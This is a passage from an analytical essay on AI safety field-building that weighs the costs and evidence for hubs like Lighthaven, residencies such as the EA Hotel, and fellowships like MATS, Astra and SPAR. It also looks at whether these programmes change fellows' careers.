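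Lighthaven charges for most of what it provides, which Habryka said made relations "a lot less weird and sycophantic". Someone who has paid for a desk owes the host nothing more, so they have less reason to please the host than someone who got it free. Lightcone asked organisations it already knew how much they would pay at most for an event, estimated its own extra costs, and charged the midpoint. For example, a group willing to pay up to $60,000 for an event that cost Lightcone $20,000 would pay $40,000.

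Even when Lightcone charges for its campus, funders still influence who can afford it, because grants pay for many AI safety events. But charging means that an organiser has to think an event is worth the price, and Lightcone no longer has to judge the merits of everyone who wants a seat.

Lighthaven also mostly hosts programmes and conferences. It has only 10 to 20 permanent residents, including Lightcone's own staff, while 100 or so people had lasting access to the offices. Habryka said he was happy to support everyone in this smaller group, but would have felt at least conflicted about supporting everyone at the offices. Most other people come for a few days or weeks and then return to colleagues elsewhere, who may see things differently. The larger events draw people from neighbouring communities, which he thought made the campus less insular.

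Pace added that the team had never decided that in-person spaces were unimportant, but had come to regret the community they first invested in. Their argument is therefore against hubs that grow a community without much regard to who is in it, and is compatible with a hub of carefully chosen people doing a great deal of good.

But choosing carefully depends on the host's judgement, and Pace had said that his own choices at the offices gave too much weight to reputation. The evidence that Lighthaven works is not much better. Habryka has guessed that about 1 per cent of the thousand most important conversations in the Bay Area in 2025 happened at its events, but nobody could check this. Lighthaven has also hosted some of the same people, since MATS has used the campus.

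### Whether safety programmes speed up AI

The most serious harm on Habryka's list was that people worried about AI had made it arrive sooner. He thought safety and EA circles had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that he would feel better about a world without those companies, though he was quite uncertain.

Public records support part of this. DeepMind's founders got to pitch to Peter Thiel, who became their biggest early investor, through a conference run by an institute concerned with AI risk. Tallinn also invested in DeepMind at the start, and later in Anthropic. Other links came after the companies were founded. Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, more than a year after its launch, and FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic in 2022. This doesn't settle whether someone else would have started similar companies at about the same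 time. All three companies were founded before the Lightcone Offices opened, so they are examples of what a community can set off rather than effects of that office.

A more ordinary worry is that fellowships train people who then take capabilities jobs. Kidd gave several reasons to think MATS did little of this. The typical fellow in 2023 was a master's or PhD student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10 per cent were undergraduates, so most would probably have worked in AI anyway. MATS advertised mainly through AI safety channels. It paid much less than an internship at a technology company, and applicants had to answer demanding questions about AI safety, which would put off people who only wanted a way into the industry.

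Some of these barriers are lower now. Anthropic's fellowship pays far more than MATS, and in summer 2026 MATS gave no separate weight to concern about AI risk in its automated grading for the empirical track.

Kidd also argued that a few fellows going into capabilities work would do little damage. He estimated that one additional typical MATS fellow working on safety was worth 5 to 10 additional typical capabilities researchers. He thought many capabilities researchers work on things like image generation that hardly matter for the risk, while safety still has plenty of easy problems left. He added that even if each cohort produced one to five capabilities researchers, which he thought very unlikely, the other fellows would more than make up for them.

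In a survey of alumni that MATS published in 2024, 49 per cent were working or interning in AI alignment or control (preventing AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned). Another 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4 per cent were working or interning on capabilities. Leaving out the independent researchers, that is 35 people in safety jobs for every one in capabilities. In a 2026 comment on Bergal's post, Kidd gave a much lower ratio, citing long-term career data from MATS that showed eight alumni in safety roles for every one in capabilities.

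Among alumni working in either safety or capabilities, the share in capabilities was about one in 36 in the survey and one in nine in the later data. The share may have risen partly because some people started in safety and moved later. The survey may also have missed some alumni who had left for capabilities work, since they had less reason to answer questions about their impact on safety. The later figure is safer to use. The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* put the number of MATS alumni at 446 in January 2026. If all of them worked in safety or capabilities, about 50 would be in capabilities. Some do neither, so the true number is probably lower.

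Whether eight to one is good enough depends on how much harm a capabilities researcher does. In the same comment, Kidd said he now thought one new safety researcher would make up for about 100 new capabilities researchers, although a figure of 10 "isn't crazy". On either figure, the harm from MATS alumni is tiny compared with the benefit. At eight to one, the harm would cancel the benefit only if each capabilities researcher did as much harm as eight safety researchers do good.

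In his messages, Habryka gave two reasons to think the harm could be much larger than Kidd allows. He suspected that people who think about advanced AI all day are far better at building it than the average AI researcher. If so, a comparison of typical researchers would miss most of the damage. He also thought that a lot of alignment research was hard to distinguish from capabilities research. His main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers who cared about safety helped develop it, and he guessed that it had removed an obstacle to selling AI products and so attracted a great deal of investment.

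One person who replied to Bergal made the related point that methods for keeping today's models well behaved may make it easier to build stronger ones, yet fail once the models are much more capable than people. If so, some of the alumni counted as working on safety belong partly in the other category. The eight-to-one figure also depends on how MATS classifies safety staff at the AI companies, which Kidd did not explain in the comment. Someone who thinks, as Habryka did, that Anthropic mainly adds another competitor to a race might count its safety staff quite differently from someone who thinks the company makes the race safer.

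Another commenter defended MATS with an invented example in which there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS adds 500 to each group. The number of capabilities researchers per safety researcher falls from ten to seven. The commenter thought this a clear improvement, even though half of the newcomers had gone into capabilities. The starting figure of 1,000 safety researchers is close to 80,000 Hours' estimate for 2025.

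But a better ratio doesn't help if the extra capabilities researchers leave safety researchers too little time. To include this effect in the example, suppose that dangerous AI is five years away, that progress speeds up in proportion to the number of capabilities researchers, and that what matters is how many person-years of safety research are completed before dangerous AI arrives. Suppose also that none of the 1,000 newcomers would otherwise have worked in AI.

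| Where the 1,000 newcomers go | Safety researchers | Capabilities researchers | Years left | Years of safety research completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 1,000 | 10,000 | 5.0 | 5,000 |
| Half to each | 1,500 | 10,500 | 4.8 | 7,100 |
| Eight to safety for every one to capabilities | 1,889 | 10,111 | 4.9 | 9,300 |
| The same, but one of them founds a company that brings dangerous AI forward by two and a half years | 1,889 | 10,111 | 2.4 | 4,600 |

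An even split still increases the total by over 40 per cent, because 500 people add proportionally more to a small field than to a big one. The assumption about speed also overstates the programme's harm, since AI progress depends on computing power and money as well as people. Alumni in ordinary capabilities jobs are therefore unlikely to cancel the benefit, but a single founder could if their company sped up AI enough. The benefits can be just as concentrated in a few people. One MATS fellow, for example, founded Apollo Research. Counting alumni by job type therefore misses most of what matters in assessing both harm and benefit.

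A commenter replying to Bergal also raised the founding of the companies, arguing that, loosely speaking, all three leading ones came out of efforts to get people to take AI risk seriously. The commenter said that anyone who counts them should probably conclude that capacity-building has done much more harm than good so far. Habryka answered that anyone who counts harms that broadly has to count benefits just as broadly, including the community that the same efforts produced. That community has a long public record of worrying about AI, and many people now turn to it when they try to understand AI. He still found it "pretty plausible" that the total was strongly negative.

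Bergal agreed with his reasoning but was more optimistic about the overall effect. She doubted that a world without the movement would have gained much useful time, and thought it would have faced the same dangers "more blindly and with less time to usefully prepare". She also expected capacity-building to speed up AI much less in future than it may have in the past, because so many people with no interest in catastrophic risk now put money and effort into AI.

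Bergal and Habryka are right that an assessment of hubs has to include both benefits and harms, but neither offers a way to measure them. Bergal's point about the future is more useful to someone deciding whether to open a hub now. When DeepMind began in 2010, hardly any companies were trying to build general AI, so one more could have changed the pace a lot. Now that several rich companies are competing, another founder from a fellowship would probably bring dangerous AI forward by much less than the two and a half years in the table.

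Habryka's rule of thumb is to judge a programme by where it sends people. He is wary of programmes that mostly send them to places that will reward them for building more powerful AI or for gaining power themselves, and he favours those that put people in a position to help others understand what is happening. By that test, a fellowship's effect on the world depends heavily on who hires its fellows afterwards, and AI companies are now among the field's largest employers.

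## The case for spreading people out

Some people agree that researchers do better in company but think the field has gathered too many of them in a few expensive cities. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs*, an online essay, names San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford and Washington as the places where most of the talent is. It proposes shared offices for new organisations, independent researchers, students and remote workers in cities that have plenty of technology workers but no AI safety hub, such as Seattle, Austin, Atlanta and Montreal. These offices would serve much the same purpose as Constellation, so the disagreement is about how many hubs the field needs and where to put them.

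### Who can move

A recent graduate can often take up a fellowship in Berkeley at a few weeks' notice, but a 45-year-old engineer with a mortgage, a working partner and two children at school usually can't, however worried they are about AI. The essay's author thinks the field loses many such people, including some who would have founded organisations. The loss matters more now that MATS and Anthropic are trying to attract experienced people.

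Defenders of the existing hubs reply that the funders and employers are already there. An office in Denver would give the engineer a desk and some colleagues, but most jobs and most potential funders of new organisations would still be elsewhere. The author hopes existing organisations would place remote staff, or whole teams, in the new offices. That would solve the problem only if employers agreed, and many prefer to have their staff together.

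A common meeting point is also hard to move. In an online debate about moving effective altruism's American centre to the East Coast, one defender of the Bay Area said people go to Berkeley largely because they expect others to be there. The main organisations would lose weeks or months of work if they moved together. According to another commenter, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group in Berkeley, once looked into moving to Bellingham, a cheaper town in Washington State, but gave up because the established community mattered too much.

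Suppose 100 people live in one city, and each gains one point for every colleague nearby. A cheaper city would give each of them 20 extra points. If all 100 moved there, everyone would be 20 points better off, but the first person to move would give up 99 points to gain 20. Moving makes a person better off only after 40 others have moved. So people can be right to stay in Berkeley even if the field as a whole would do better elsewhere, and their staying is only weak evidence that Berkeley is the best place.

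The example assumes that the hundredth colleague helps as much as the first. If people benefit only from the 30 or so they get to know well, three hubs of 33 would serve them about as well as one hub of 100, and more people would live near a hub. Much of the disagreement is about how quickly the benefit of each extra colleague shrinks, which neither side has measured.

The essay concedes that a new hub might do harm by drawing people away from the main ones, and that anyone who could run it well has other valuable things to do. An office also needs users before it opens, but a local community may need an office before it can grow. One reader suggested considering each city separately, and thought a hub in Boston was long overdue but that Seattle should wait until more was happening there.

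### What the smaller cities lose

*One hub, or many?*, a question posted on LessWrong, describes a complaint its author had heard for years from people in other cities. The best people in a local group move to the Bay Area, and the group gets worse or disappears. Newcomers then have nobody good to talk to in person unless they move too, which puts many of them off.

An organiser of the effective altruism group in Edinburgh used to share this resentment, because members felt that Oxford was taking their best people, but later decided that the feeling was tribal. Members who stay describe their work at monthly meetings, but the group never sees what those who leave achieve. The organiser of an AI safety group in Brisbane openly expects its most committed members to leave for London or the Bay Area, and has been planning handovers like those student groups use.

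Whether a local group finds a new organiser may matter more than whether people leave it. A group that sends one good person a year to a hub for ten years adds ten people to the field, but if the organiser leaves first and nobody takes over, it adds only one. A hub that depends on recruits from elsewhere therefore has reason to help fund the groups that supply them.

Another argument for spreading out is that people who live close together come to think alike. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* says the British and Bay Area communities already have different priorities, and that arguing with each other improves the work of both. In the East Coast debate, one critic said the Bay Area's culture put people out of touch with the world's actual problems. Another participant asked whether that wasn't true of any city in the rich world.

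A participant who knew Boston said it was more relaxed than the Bay Area, where it was fairly clear who belonged to an elite with access to the best offices. But they expected Boston to develop the same hierarchy if it grew as important. If so, moving everyone to another city would achieve little, but several smaller hubs might help. Even then, distance alone won't guarantee independent views, because people in different cities read the same forums and many depend on the same funder.

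### What living in a hub costs

*Most EAs should probably not be living in high cost-of-living (HCOL) areas* gives the example of a one-bedroom flat in Sheffield, about two hours from London by train, which its writer bought for £70,000. It estimates that housing in London costs three to six times as much. People with money to spare can start an organisation that might fail, hold out for the right job, or take time to learn something new. It also argues that most people overestimate what a hub does for them, especially after the first one to three months.

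That is a weak argument against fellowships, because the author makes an exception for newcomers to the field, who benefit from every introduction. A MATS fellowship lasts about as long as the period when the author thinks a hub helps most. The argument is much stronger against staying in a hub for years afterwards.

Many of the author's friends in hubs work from home most days, attend at most two events a month, and barely talk to anyone when they go to a shared office. One commenter replied that this could still mean 10 to 20 events a year, which they considered a lot, and that a few conversations a week add up. Others pointed out that salaries are often higher in expensive cities and that policy staff have to be near government. One commenter argued that nobody can save more than they spend, whereas the right city might multiply their earnings or impact by ten. The limit on savings is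 real, but the commenter gave no reason to think tenfold gains are common.

One reader suspected "a large drop in impact" after leaving a hub. They had spent six months in Oxford and four years in London before moving home to Melbourne, and they still went to one or two conferences a year. They missed the deeper connections and the chance conversations at work. But they thought that living outside a hub in the same country and time zone would reduce their impact less, because meetings are awkward from Melbourne and few employers will hire there. Their experience is therefore weaker evidence against moving to another UK city, such as Sheffield, than against moving to Australia.

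Another reader moved to Paraguay, saved 80 to 90 per cent of their earnings and used the money to start an organisation called Sentinel. They admitted that they might have achieved more in the United States if living there had helped them raise funds.

The extra cost can be small for someone young and frugal. A commenter who was spending a few months in San Francisco estimated it at about $1,100 a month compared with living in a cheaper European city, with more than half going towards membership of a shared office. But they slept in a very cheap shared flat and lived on beans, protein powder and leftovers from the office. They thought the office made them much more productive but couldn't say confidently that it was worth the money. They also thought the case for living elsewhere was stronger for people starting a family. High prices therefore keep out many of the same experienced people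 who find it hardest to move.

### Temporary residencies

If most of the benefit comes in the first few months, people could spend a season together and then go home. In October 2021 FTX invited people already working on EA projects to the Bahamas, where it had its headquarters. FTX Foundation's *FTX EA Fellowships* (2021) offered 10 to 25 people $10,000 each, travel, a shared office and up to six months' housing.

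Caroline Ellison, who helped run FTX's sister trading firm, said in response to questions about the plan that FTX had moved to the Bahamas mainly because the government was friendly to cryptocurrency. She also said a group of effective altruists could become "a somewhat influential force" in such a small country. She thought the fellowship might suit PhD students, founders, and organisers of local groups who wanted to work side by side.

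One commenter called the plan "insanely tone-deaf", and another worried that the visitors would hardly mix with Bahamians. A third defended it as a reasonable bet to build a community next to the richest company in EA. That company collapsed 13 months after the announcement. Being near a funder is also one of the main arguments for established hubs like the Bay Area and London, but they have many employers and more than one funder, so one failure would hurt them less.

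In Prague, a group called Epistea hosted 25 long-term residents and over 300 international visitors between September and December 2022. Epistea's *Announcing the Prague Fall Season 2023* explains that a fixed season gives people a reason to come at the same time. Big conferences also do this, but only for a few days. For 2023, Epistea planned a ten-week residency for six to ten teams, each of which had to finish something, such as a paper or workshop, or reach a milestone. This requirement would make the results easier to judge than those of a programme that only provides desks.

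The best accounts come from Mexico City, where organisers hosted 11 fellows and 91 visitors between November 2022 and January 2023. According to the announcement, *Mexico EA Fellowship*, one aim was to connect people from Mexico and the rest of Latin America with the international community. The programme cost about $333,000, or $3,300 per participant, for an average stay of around four weeks. Housing and food made up more than 60 per cent of this, and the office only 13 per cent.

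The organisers counted 714 new connections, at a cost of $466 each. EAGxLATAM, a three-day EA conference in the same city in February 2024, reported $83 per connection. A connection from the residency would need to be worth almost six times as much to be equally good value. It might be, since the organisers said most were close, and people who share meals for a month get to know each other better than people who meet for half an hour. But a count of connections doesn't show whether anyone got a job or started a project because of them.

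Thirty per cent of those who answered the organisers' survey valued their stay at more than $10,000. About 41 people answered, so roughly a dozen people received at least $120,000 of value between them, well short of the total cost. Some of them may have valued their stay much more highly, and this figure leaves out the value to the other respondents. One participant pointed out that the money could instead have paid eight community organisers in Latin America for a year. The organisers replied that funding had been available for both at the time. The residency also did less than planned, because the organisers had to cancel their public events when FTX collapsed.

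Another group hoped to rent an office for about 25 people in Cape Town for six months, partly to support effective altruists in Africa and partly to give people from the northern hemisphere somewhere sunny to spend the winter. A local reader warned that these aims conflicted, because Lagos or Nairobi would be a better base for reaching Africans. The group never ran the pilot because it lacked staff and would have competed with the Mexico City residency for the same people. One organiser later said that before trying again, they would want more data on how useful the residencies in Prague, Mexico City and Zanzibar had been.

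People have still kept starting residencies. One resident at a newer residency in Da Nang, Vietnam, paid less for food and housing together than for housing alone in previous cities, and said that living with people for three weeks showed whether they would be good to work with. But the resident thought remote work was best for most EA organisations, mostly because it attracts talent.

### The EA Hotel

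The longest-running cheap alternative is CEEALAR, better known as the EA Hotel, which opened in 2018 in Blackpool, a seaside town in the north of England. It houses about 20 people at a time who are doing research, changing career or starting a project. It is for people funders tend to overlook because they have no track record. CEEALAR says it can support them for about half the cost of London or San Francisco. The first stay is short, so staff can see how someone works before offering more time.

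CEEALAR reported that its residents were 106 per cent more productive, or more than twice as productive, as they would have been elsewhere, but nobody observed what they would have done elsewhere. A former resident quoted in CEEALAR's *Our Alumni* estimated a gain of at least eight hours a week, which is 20 per cent of a 40-hour week. Residents who had a good experience are more likely to write testimonials, so this person's gain may be higher than average.

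The larger figure is possible, though. Someone who would otherwise spend half the week earning rent can double their research time by moving into free housing, even if they never speak to the other residents. But that gain comes from the money, and a grant to live cheaply anywhere would have the same effect.

CEEALAR's best example of a lasting result is ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps. The organisers of its first British camp met at the hotel, and one of them later co-founded ML4Good as an organisation, with a grant to run 18 camps. A proper evaluation would have to follow all the residents, including those who drifted. CEEALAR planned to start in 2026, checking on former residents after 6, 12 and 24 months.

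In late 2025 it had about four months of money left and needed £30,000 to stop its roof from collapsing. It was also considering a three-month AI safety fellowship, partly because funders find a structured programme easier to judge than free rooms. Some supporters objected that the field already has many fellowships and few places where people can work without having to impress anyone.

### What a place costs

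An office's cost per person depends on who is counted. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* lists monthly costs of $70,000 for rent, $35,000 for food and drink and $5,000 for contractors, plus about $75,000 a year of staff time. At those rates, and leaving out staff time, the offices would have cost about $2.1 million over their 19 months, or roughly $4,000 for each of the 500 to 600 people who used them. Many of those people came only briefly, and divided among the 100 or so with standing access, the cost was about $1,100 each per month. Lightcone also paid about one and a half times as much rent as it needed to, because it wanted to open quickly and be free to leave.

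A fellowship costs far more per person. Opportunity Desk (2026), a listings site, reports a total stipend of $12,500 and $20,000 for computing for MATS's autumn 2026 cohort. Under the winter 2027 terms, a technical fellow could receive up to about $62,000 over 12 weeks. An empirical fellow on Constellation's Astra programme gets $42,000 over five months and up to $75,000 for computing.

| Programme or office | What the figure covers | Cost per person | Per month |
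|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Offices, standing access | Desk, food, contractors | – | $1,100 |
| EA Hotel, 2026 budget divided by 20 residents | Room, board, workspace, staff | – | $1,500 |
| Mexico City residency | Housing, office, food, activities | $2,400 for 4 weeks | $2,600 |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | Stipend and computing | $32,500 for 10 weeks | $13,000 |
| Astra, empirical | Stipend and computing | Up to $117,000 for 5 months | $23,400 |
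| SPAR | No stipend | – | – |

The Mexico City row leaves out flights. The figures for MATS and Astra leave out offices, staff and mentors' time, as well as the housing, meals and travel that MATS provides. But most of what they include has little to do with bringing people together, because a full-time researcher in Sheffield would also need an income and just as much computing for the same experiments.

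Suppose working in a hub adds $3,100 a month to the cost of a researcher, with $1,100 going to a desk and food and $2,000 to more expensive housing. A researcher on Astra's terms costs $23,400 a month wherever they are, so the hub would have to make them 13 per cent more productive to pay for itself. Someone who does no experiments and costs only the $8,400 stipend would have to become 37 per cent more productive. Hubs are therefore easier to justify for people whose work is already expensive.

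### The remote alternative

SPAR is part-time, remote and unpaid. Participants work with a mentor for three months. A 2025 round took about 300 people, and the spring 2026 round was bigger, with more than 130 projects, which SPAR called the most in any AI safety research fellowship to date.

Participants give 5 to 20 hours a week, so 300 of them would put in between 19,500 and 78,000 hours over 13 weeks. A MATS cohort of 120, each working 40 hours a week for ten weeks, would put in 48,000 hours and cost about $3.9 million in stipends and computing. The two programmes may therefore produce similar amounts of work at very different costs.

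The research done at SPAR and MATS is probably not equivalent. SPAR has taken people with no research experience, and its mentors are typically at the level of a late-stage PhD student or a MATS fellow. Kidd, who runs MATS, said he would bet that the average SPAR participant's research has significantly less impact than the average MATS fellow's, though he accepted there might be plenty of other reasons for a gap. One is that MATS rejects far more applicants.

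SPAR's low price also excludes the income its participants may give up. Someone who would otherwise spend those hours in paid work at $30 an hour loses about $2,000 to $7,800. The programme therefore favours people with savings or free evenings, but it also lets the 45-year-old engineer try research without leaving home or resigning. Some programmes combine in-person and remote work. In 2026, the Cambridge AI Safety Hub ran one in which teams spent a week together and then worked remotely for eight to ten weeks.

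### How much sooner fellows would have to start

A fellowship can justify its higher cost if its fellows reach useful work sooner than through something like SPAR. Each fellow has to save (C − R) ÷ V months, where C is the extra cost, R is the value of the research done during the fellowship, and V is the value of a month's work afterwards. The table uses the stipend and computing figures for C and treats SPAR as free. The first two values of V are the monthly stipends that Astra and Anthropic pay their fellows. The third is about three times Astra's stipend, for readers who think safety researchers are worth much more than their pay.

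| Value of a month's later work | MATS, if its research is worth nothing | MATS, if its research is worth half its cost | Astra, if its research is worth nothing | Astra, if its research is worth half its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8,400 | 3.9 months | 1.9 months | 13.9 months | 7.0 months |
| $16,700 | 1.9 months | 1.0 month | 7.0 months | 3.5 months |
| $25,000 | 1.3 months | 0.7 months | 4.7 months | 2.3 months |

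Housing, travel and staff would raise these figures. If they added $20,000 per fellow, the figure for MATS would rise from 3.9 months to 6.3. Astra has to save its fellows more time mainly because it spends so much on computing, but that money also pays for experiments. If the experiments are worth what they cost, Astra only has to save each fellow enough time to cover the $42,000 stipend, which is five months at the lowest value of V and less than two at the highest.

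Catherine Brewer thought a student community had saved her six months. That saving would be enough for MATS in every cell of the table and for Astra in half of them, though a student community costs much less than either. The table's figures are also averages across all fellows, so if only one MATS fellow in four starts any sooner, and their research during the programme is worth nothing, that fellow would have to save nearly 16 months at the lowest value of V.

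## Would the fellows have got there anyway?

A fellowship is worth its cost only if it gets people into useful work sooner, or more reliably, than they would have without it. Sceptics say that successful alumni are no evidence of this. A programme that admits the one applicant in twenty with the best research record and references will have successful alumni even if it does nothing for them.

Most people who apply to MATS have already read about AI safety and decided they might want to work on it. Jamie Bernardi, who ran BlueDot's AI safety courses, wrote in 2024 that people take a course because the subject already interests them, so its organisers can never know which later steps it caused. A fellowship may admit someone who has been moving towards the field for two years, pay them for three months, and then count their next job as a result of the fellowship.

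*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), by Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, reviewed what 17 programmes had published about their results. None had compared its participants with rejected applicants or any other group. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and only one gave a full cost per outcome. Programmes that discussed what would have happened without them relied on participants' own estimates. None had published anything on whether employers could otherwise have hired someone as good, which also affects how much a placement adds. The closest she found was a statement by 80,000 Hours that in 15 of its headhunting cases the employer hired someone it had not otherwise been considering.

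### What the programmes' records show

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 people (46 per cent) replied. Of those who replied, 78 per cent were working on alignment or control, including as independent researchers. Since starting MATS, 68 per cent had published alignment research, most commonly as LessWrong posts. Sixty-three per cent had met a research collaborator through the programme, while 15 per cent had made none of the kinds of connection listed in the survey.

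The share of alumni working on alignment could be far from the reported 78 per cent, because only 46 per cent of alumni replied. That response rate implies about 157 alumni, of whom about 85 did not reply. If none of those 85 worked on alignment, the true share would be 36 per cent, and if all of them did, it would be 90 per cent. Neither extreme is likely, but people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it, so the true share is probably below 78 per cent.

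MATS also followed up the 36 fellows who stayed on for its four-month extension in spring 2024, and heard from 18 of them about five months after it ended. Eleven of the 18 (61 per cent) were working full time on AI safety, four were doing some safety-related work, and three had no job. Six of the 18 were independent researchers. Most fellows had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to and succeeded. "Working in AI safety" can therefore mean having a permanent job at an established organisation, or living on a few months of grant money while looking for one.

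In the third quarter of 2025, MATS surveyed its alumni again and got 123 replies. It gave no response rate, but 123 would be a little over a quarter of the 446 alumni it had by January 2026. The results are hard to use. According to the written summary, 50 to 80 per cent or more of each cohort worked at AI safety organisations. The accompanying table, which covers 106 of the respondents, puts about 95 per cent of them at AI safety organisations and about 81 per cent at leading AI companies. Someone on a company's safety team could belong in both groups, but 81 per cent at leading AI companies is far more than any other count suggests. The most likely explanation is a mistake in sorting the answers.

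These results come from the unsigned 2026 analysis of MATS's selection process. It draws on MATS's internal records, but MATS doesn't seem to have publicly endorsed its conclusions. In MATS's notes on the data, one problem is described as "saved to project memory", which suggests that an AI agent did much of the work. These are reasons to be cautious about the results here and about the analysis's findings on coding tests and mentors' ratings. According to the analysis, the survey attracted engaged and successful alumni, so its results are an upper limit.

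Constellation says that over 80 per cent of Astra's first cohort now work full time in AI safety. It doesn't say how many fellows that was, how many it traced, or which jobs count.

*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* is the widest count, covering nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI and the Cambridge-based ERA. Christopher Clay collected 647 LinkedIn profiles and found that around 80 per cent of alumni were still working in AI safety. When a reader asked how he had defined this, he said he had no formal definition and had been "eyeballing it a bit". His sample included some people who were still on a fellowship. It also left out anyone who did not mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who have moved to another career may well not mention it.

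Clay needed less judgement to count repeat fellowships. Of the 647 fellows, 72 (11 per cent) had gone on to another fellowship. The share was 7 per cent at MATS, 20 per cent at ERA (the highest of the nine programmes) and zero at the two smallest. Clay thought repeat fellowships looked inefficient, but one reader replied that some people need six months to change career instead of three. In all, 139 fellows had done more than one fellowship, so adding up the programmes' own totals would count some careers twice.

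Some of the other figures are even weaker. Thomas-Walters found LASR Labs' 90 per cent figure only in recruitment posts, and a figure from Talos, a European policy fellowship, only in a donation appeal. BlueDot does not define "impactful role".

| Programme | People counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, first four programmes | 72 of about 157 | 78% in alignment or control work |
| MATS extension, spring 2024 | 18 of 36 | 61% full time in AI safety |
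| Astra, first cohort | Not stated | Over 80% full time in AI safety |
| Nine fellowships | 647 LinkedIn profiles | About 80% in AI safety |
| LASR Labs | Not stated | 90% have worked in AI safety or security |
| Talos | 83 | 70% |
| BlueDot | Not stated | 25% in "impactful roles" within six months |

These figures are good evidence that many fellows stay in the field, at least for a year or two. The programmes would be hard to defend if most alumni left. But people who think the fellows would have got there anyway would also expect high figures.

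### What an 80 per cent placement rate could mean

Suppose 96 of the 120 fellows in a MATS cohort, or 80 per cent, work in AI safety two years later. The number of careers the programme added depends on how many of the 120 would have been working in the field without it. The table shows the cost per added career, based on the $3.9 million that such a cohort costs in stipends and computing.

| Share who would have got there anyway | Careers added | Cost per added career |
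|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | – |
| 75% | 6 | $650,000 |
| 70% | 12 | $325,000 |
| 50% | 36 | $108,000 |
| 20% | 72 | $54,000 |

Every row of the table has the same 96 people at work, so observing them at MATS would not show which row is correct. If half of the added fellows took jobs that someone equally good would otherwise have filled, the cost per added career would double.

Even $325,000 is cheap for a 30-year career, at about $11,000 a year. If the career lasts five years, because the person leaves or AI takes over the work, it comes to $65,000 a year, closer to the cost of paying a junior researcher directly. The table also leaves out the value of getting people into the field sooner when they would have entered it anyway.

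One evaluation has tried to estimate how many participants would not have entered the field without a programme. The organisers of AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into project teams for a few weeks, paid a research firm to assess it. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Holton and Yagudin (2024) traced 101 people from three online camps. Forty-eight had published something on AI or AI safety. Twenty-one had published nothing before the camp and had since published something unconnected with their camp project. After excluding those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, Holton and Yagudin counted eight people whose careers the camp had plausibly redirected.

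Counting published alumni would give 48 per cent, while the camp's estimated effect is 8 per cent. Sam Holton, who carried out the study, expected to find almost nobody and was surprised to find several clear cases. In a separate survey, 4 of 24 respondents called the camp pivotal, and another 8 said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. Only about a tenth of all participants answered, so if the camp was pivotal for nobody else, the share who found it pivotal falls to 1.6 per cent of all participants.

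Holton and Yagudin settled on an estimate of 5 to 10 per cent. The firm's directors had attended the camp, but they left the investigation to Holton. The estimate could be too high, because some of the eight might have changed course anyway, or too low, because the camp might have been decisive for some of the experienced people who were excluded.

An 8-point effect at MATS would add about ten careers per cohort, at a cost of roughly $400,000 each. MATS gives people far more time and supervision than an online camp, which should make its effect larger. But it picks people who are further along, and more of them would probably have entered the field anyway.

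### What fellows say they would otherwise have done

MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows to finish the sentence "If MATS didn't exist, this winter I would most likely be…". Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that 24 per cent said they would have done alignment research without a mentor and 13 per cent with one. Another 21 per cent said they would have worked at a technology company on something other than alignment, and 13 per cent would have taken classes.

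These answers are better evidence than most because the fellows gave them at the start, before they had enjoyed the programme or got a job out of it. More than a third expected to be doing alignment research that winter anyway. The programme gave them a mentor, colleagues and money, so it could only help by making their work faster or better. One said they would be doing similar research "but more independently and with less mentorship".

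The 37 per cent figure probably underestimates how many would have ended up in the field anyway. It covers one winter, and someone who spent that winter at a technology company could have applied again in the summer, though some of those planning to work alone would have run out of money or given up. If 37 per cent were right, a programme with an 80 per cent placement rate would add about 52 careers per cohort, at around $75,000 each. If the true figure were 60 per cent, which seems at least as plausible, the programme would add 24, at more than twice the cost per career.

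One fellow's alternative to MATS was the Astra Fellowship or, if that didn't exist either, a return to their PhD. If only MATS closed, some of its fellows would move to a similar programme and lose little, but they wouldn't have that option if every fellowship closed. A donor choosing between MATS and Astra should therefore expect a smaller effect from each than Coefficient Giving, which funds both, should expect from the two together.

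Rocket and colleagues found that 74 per cent of the mentors who answered would otherwise have spent their mentoring time on projects they were already pursuing. The programme therefore displaces some senior research, which a count of fellows' jobs leaves out.

In the 2024 MATS alumni survey, 78 per cent said their publications "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. MATS reported the two answers as one figure, although they mean very different things. Ten per cent said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14 per cent by one to six months.

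If the first group saved nine months on average and the second three and a half, the average across all respondents is about 1.4 months. MATS has to save each fellow between 0.7 and 3.9 months to cover its stipends and computing, so 1.4 months would be enough under the more generous assumptions but not the others. This estimate leaves out papers that would never have been written without MATS, and publishing a paper sooner doesn't necessarily mean starting a career sooner. But these are the only figures MATS has published on how much time its alumni think they saved.

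Thirty per cent of the same alumni said they would have come without a stipend. Thomas-Walters calls this possibly the most significant finding in the survey, because people keen enough to work unpaid are the ones most likely to have found their own way into the field. That is reasonable, but people would also come unpaid if they thought the programme would help them a lot. Several who had named low stipends in an earlier survey explained that they had savings or a job to return to, and MATS was already giving them housing and food. The finding is more useful for setting the stipend than for judging whether the programme works.

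A few alumni thought MATS had made things worse. One thought they would probably have become a better engineer by staying in their old job. Another came away feeling they had no place in the field, and lost some of their interest in it. Disappointed alumni may be under-represented among the 46 per cent who replied.

### Whether selectors can spot talent

The sceptics' argument holds only if selectors can tell who will do well. If a programme chose at random from its applicants, those it admitted would be no better than those it turned away, and the programme would have caused any later difference between the two groups.

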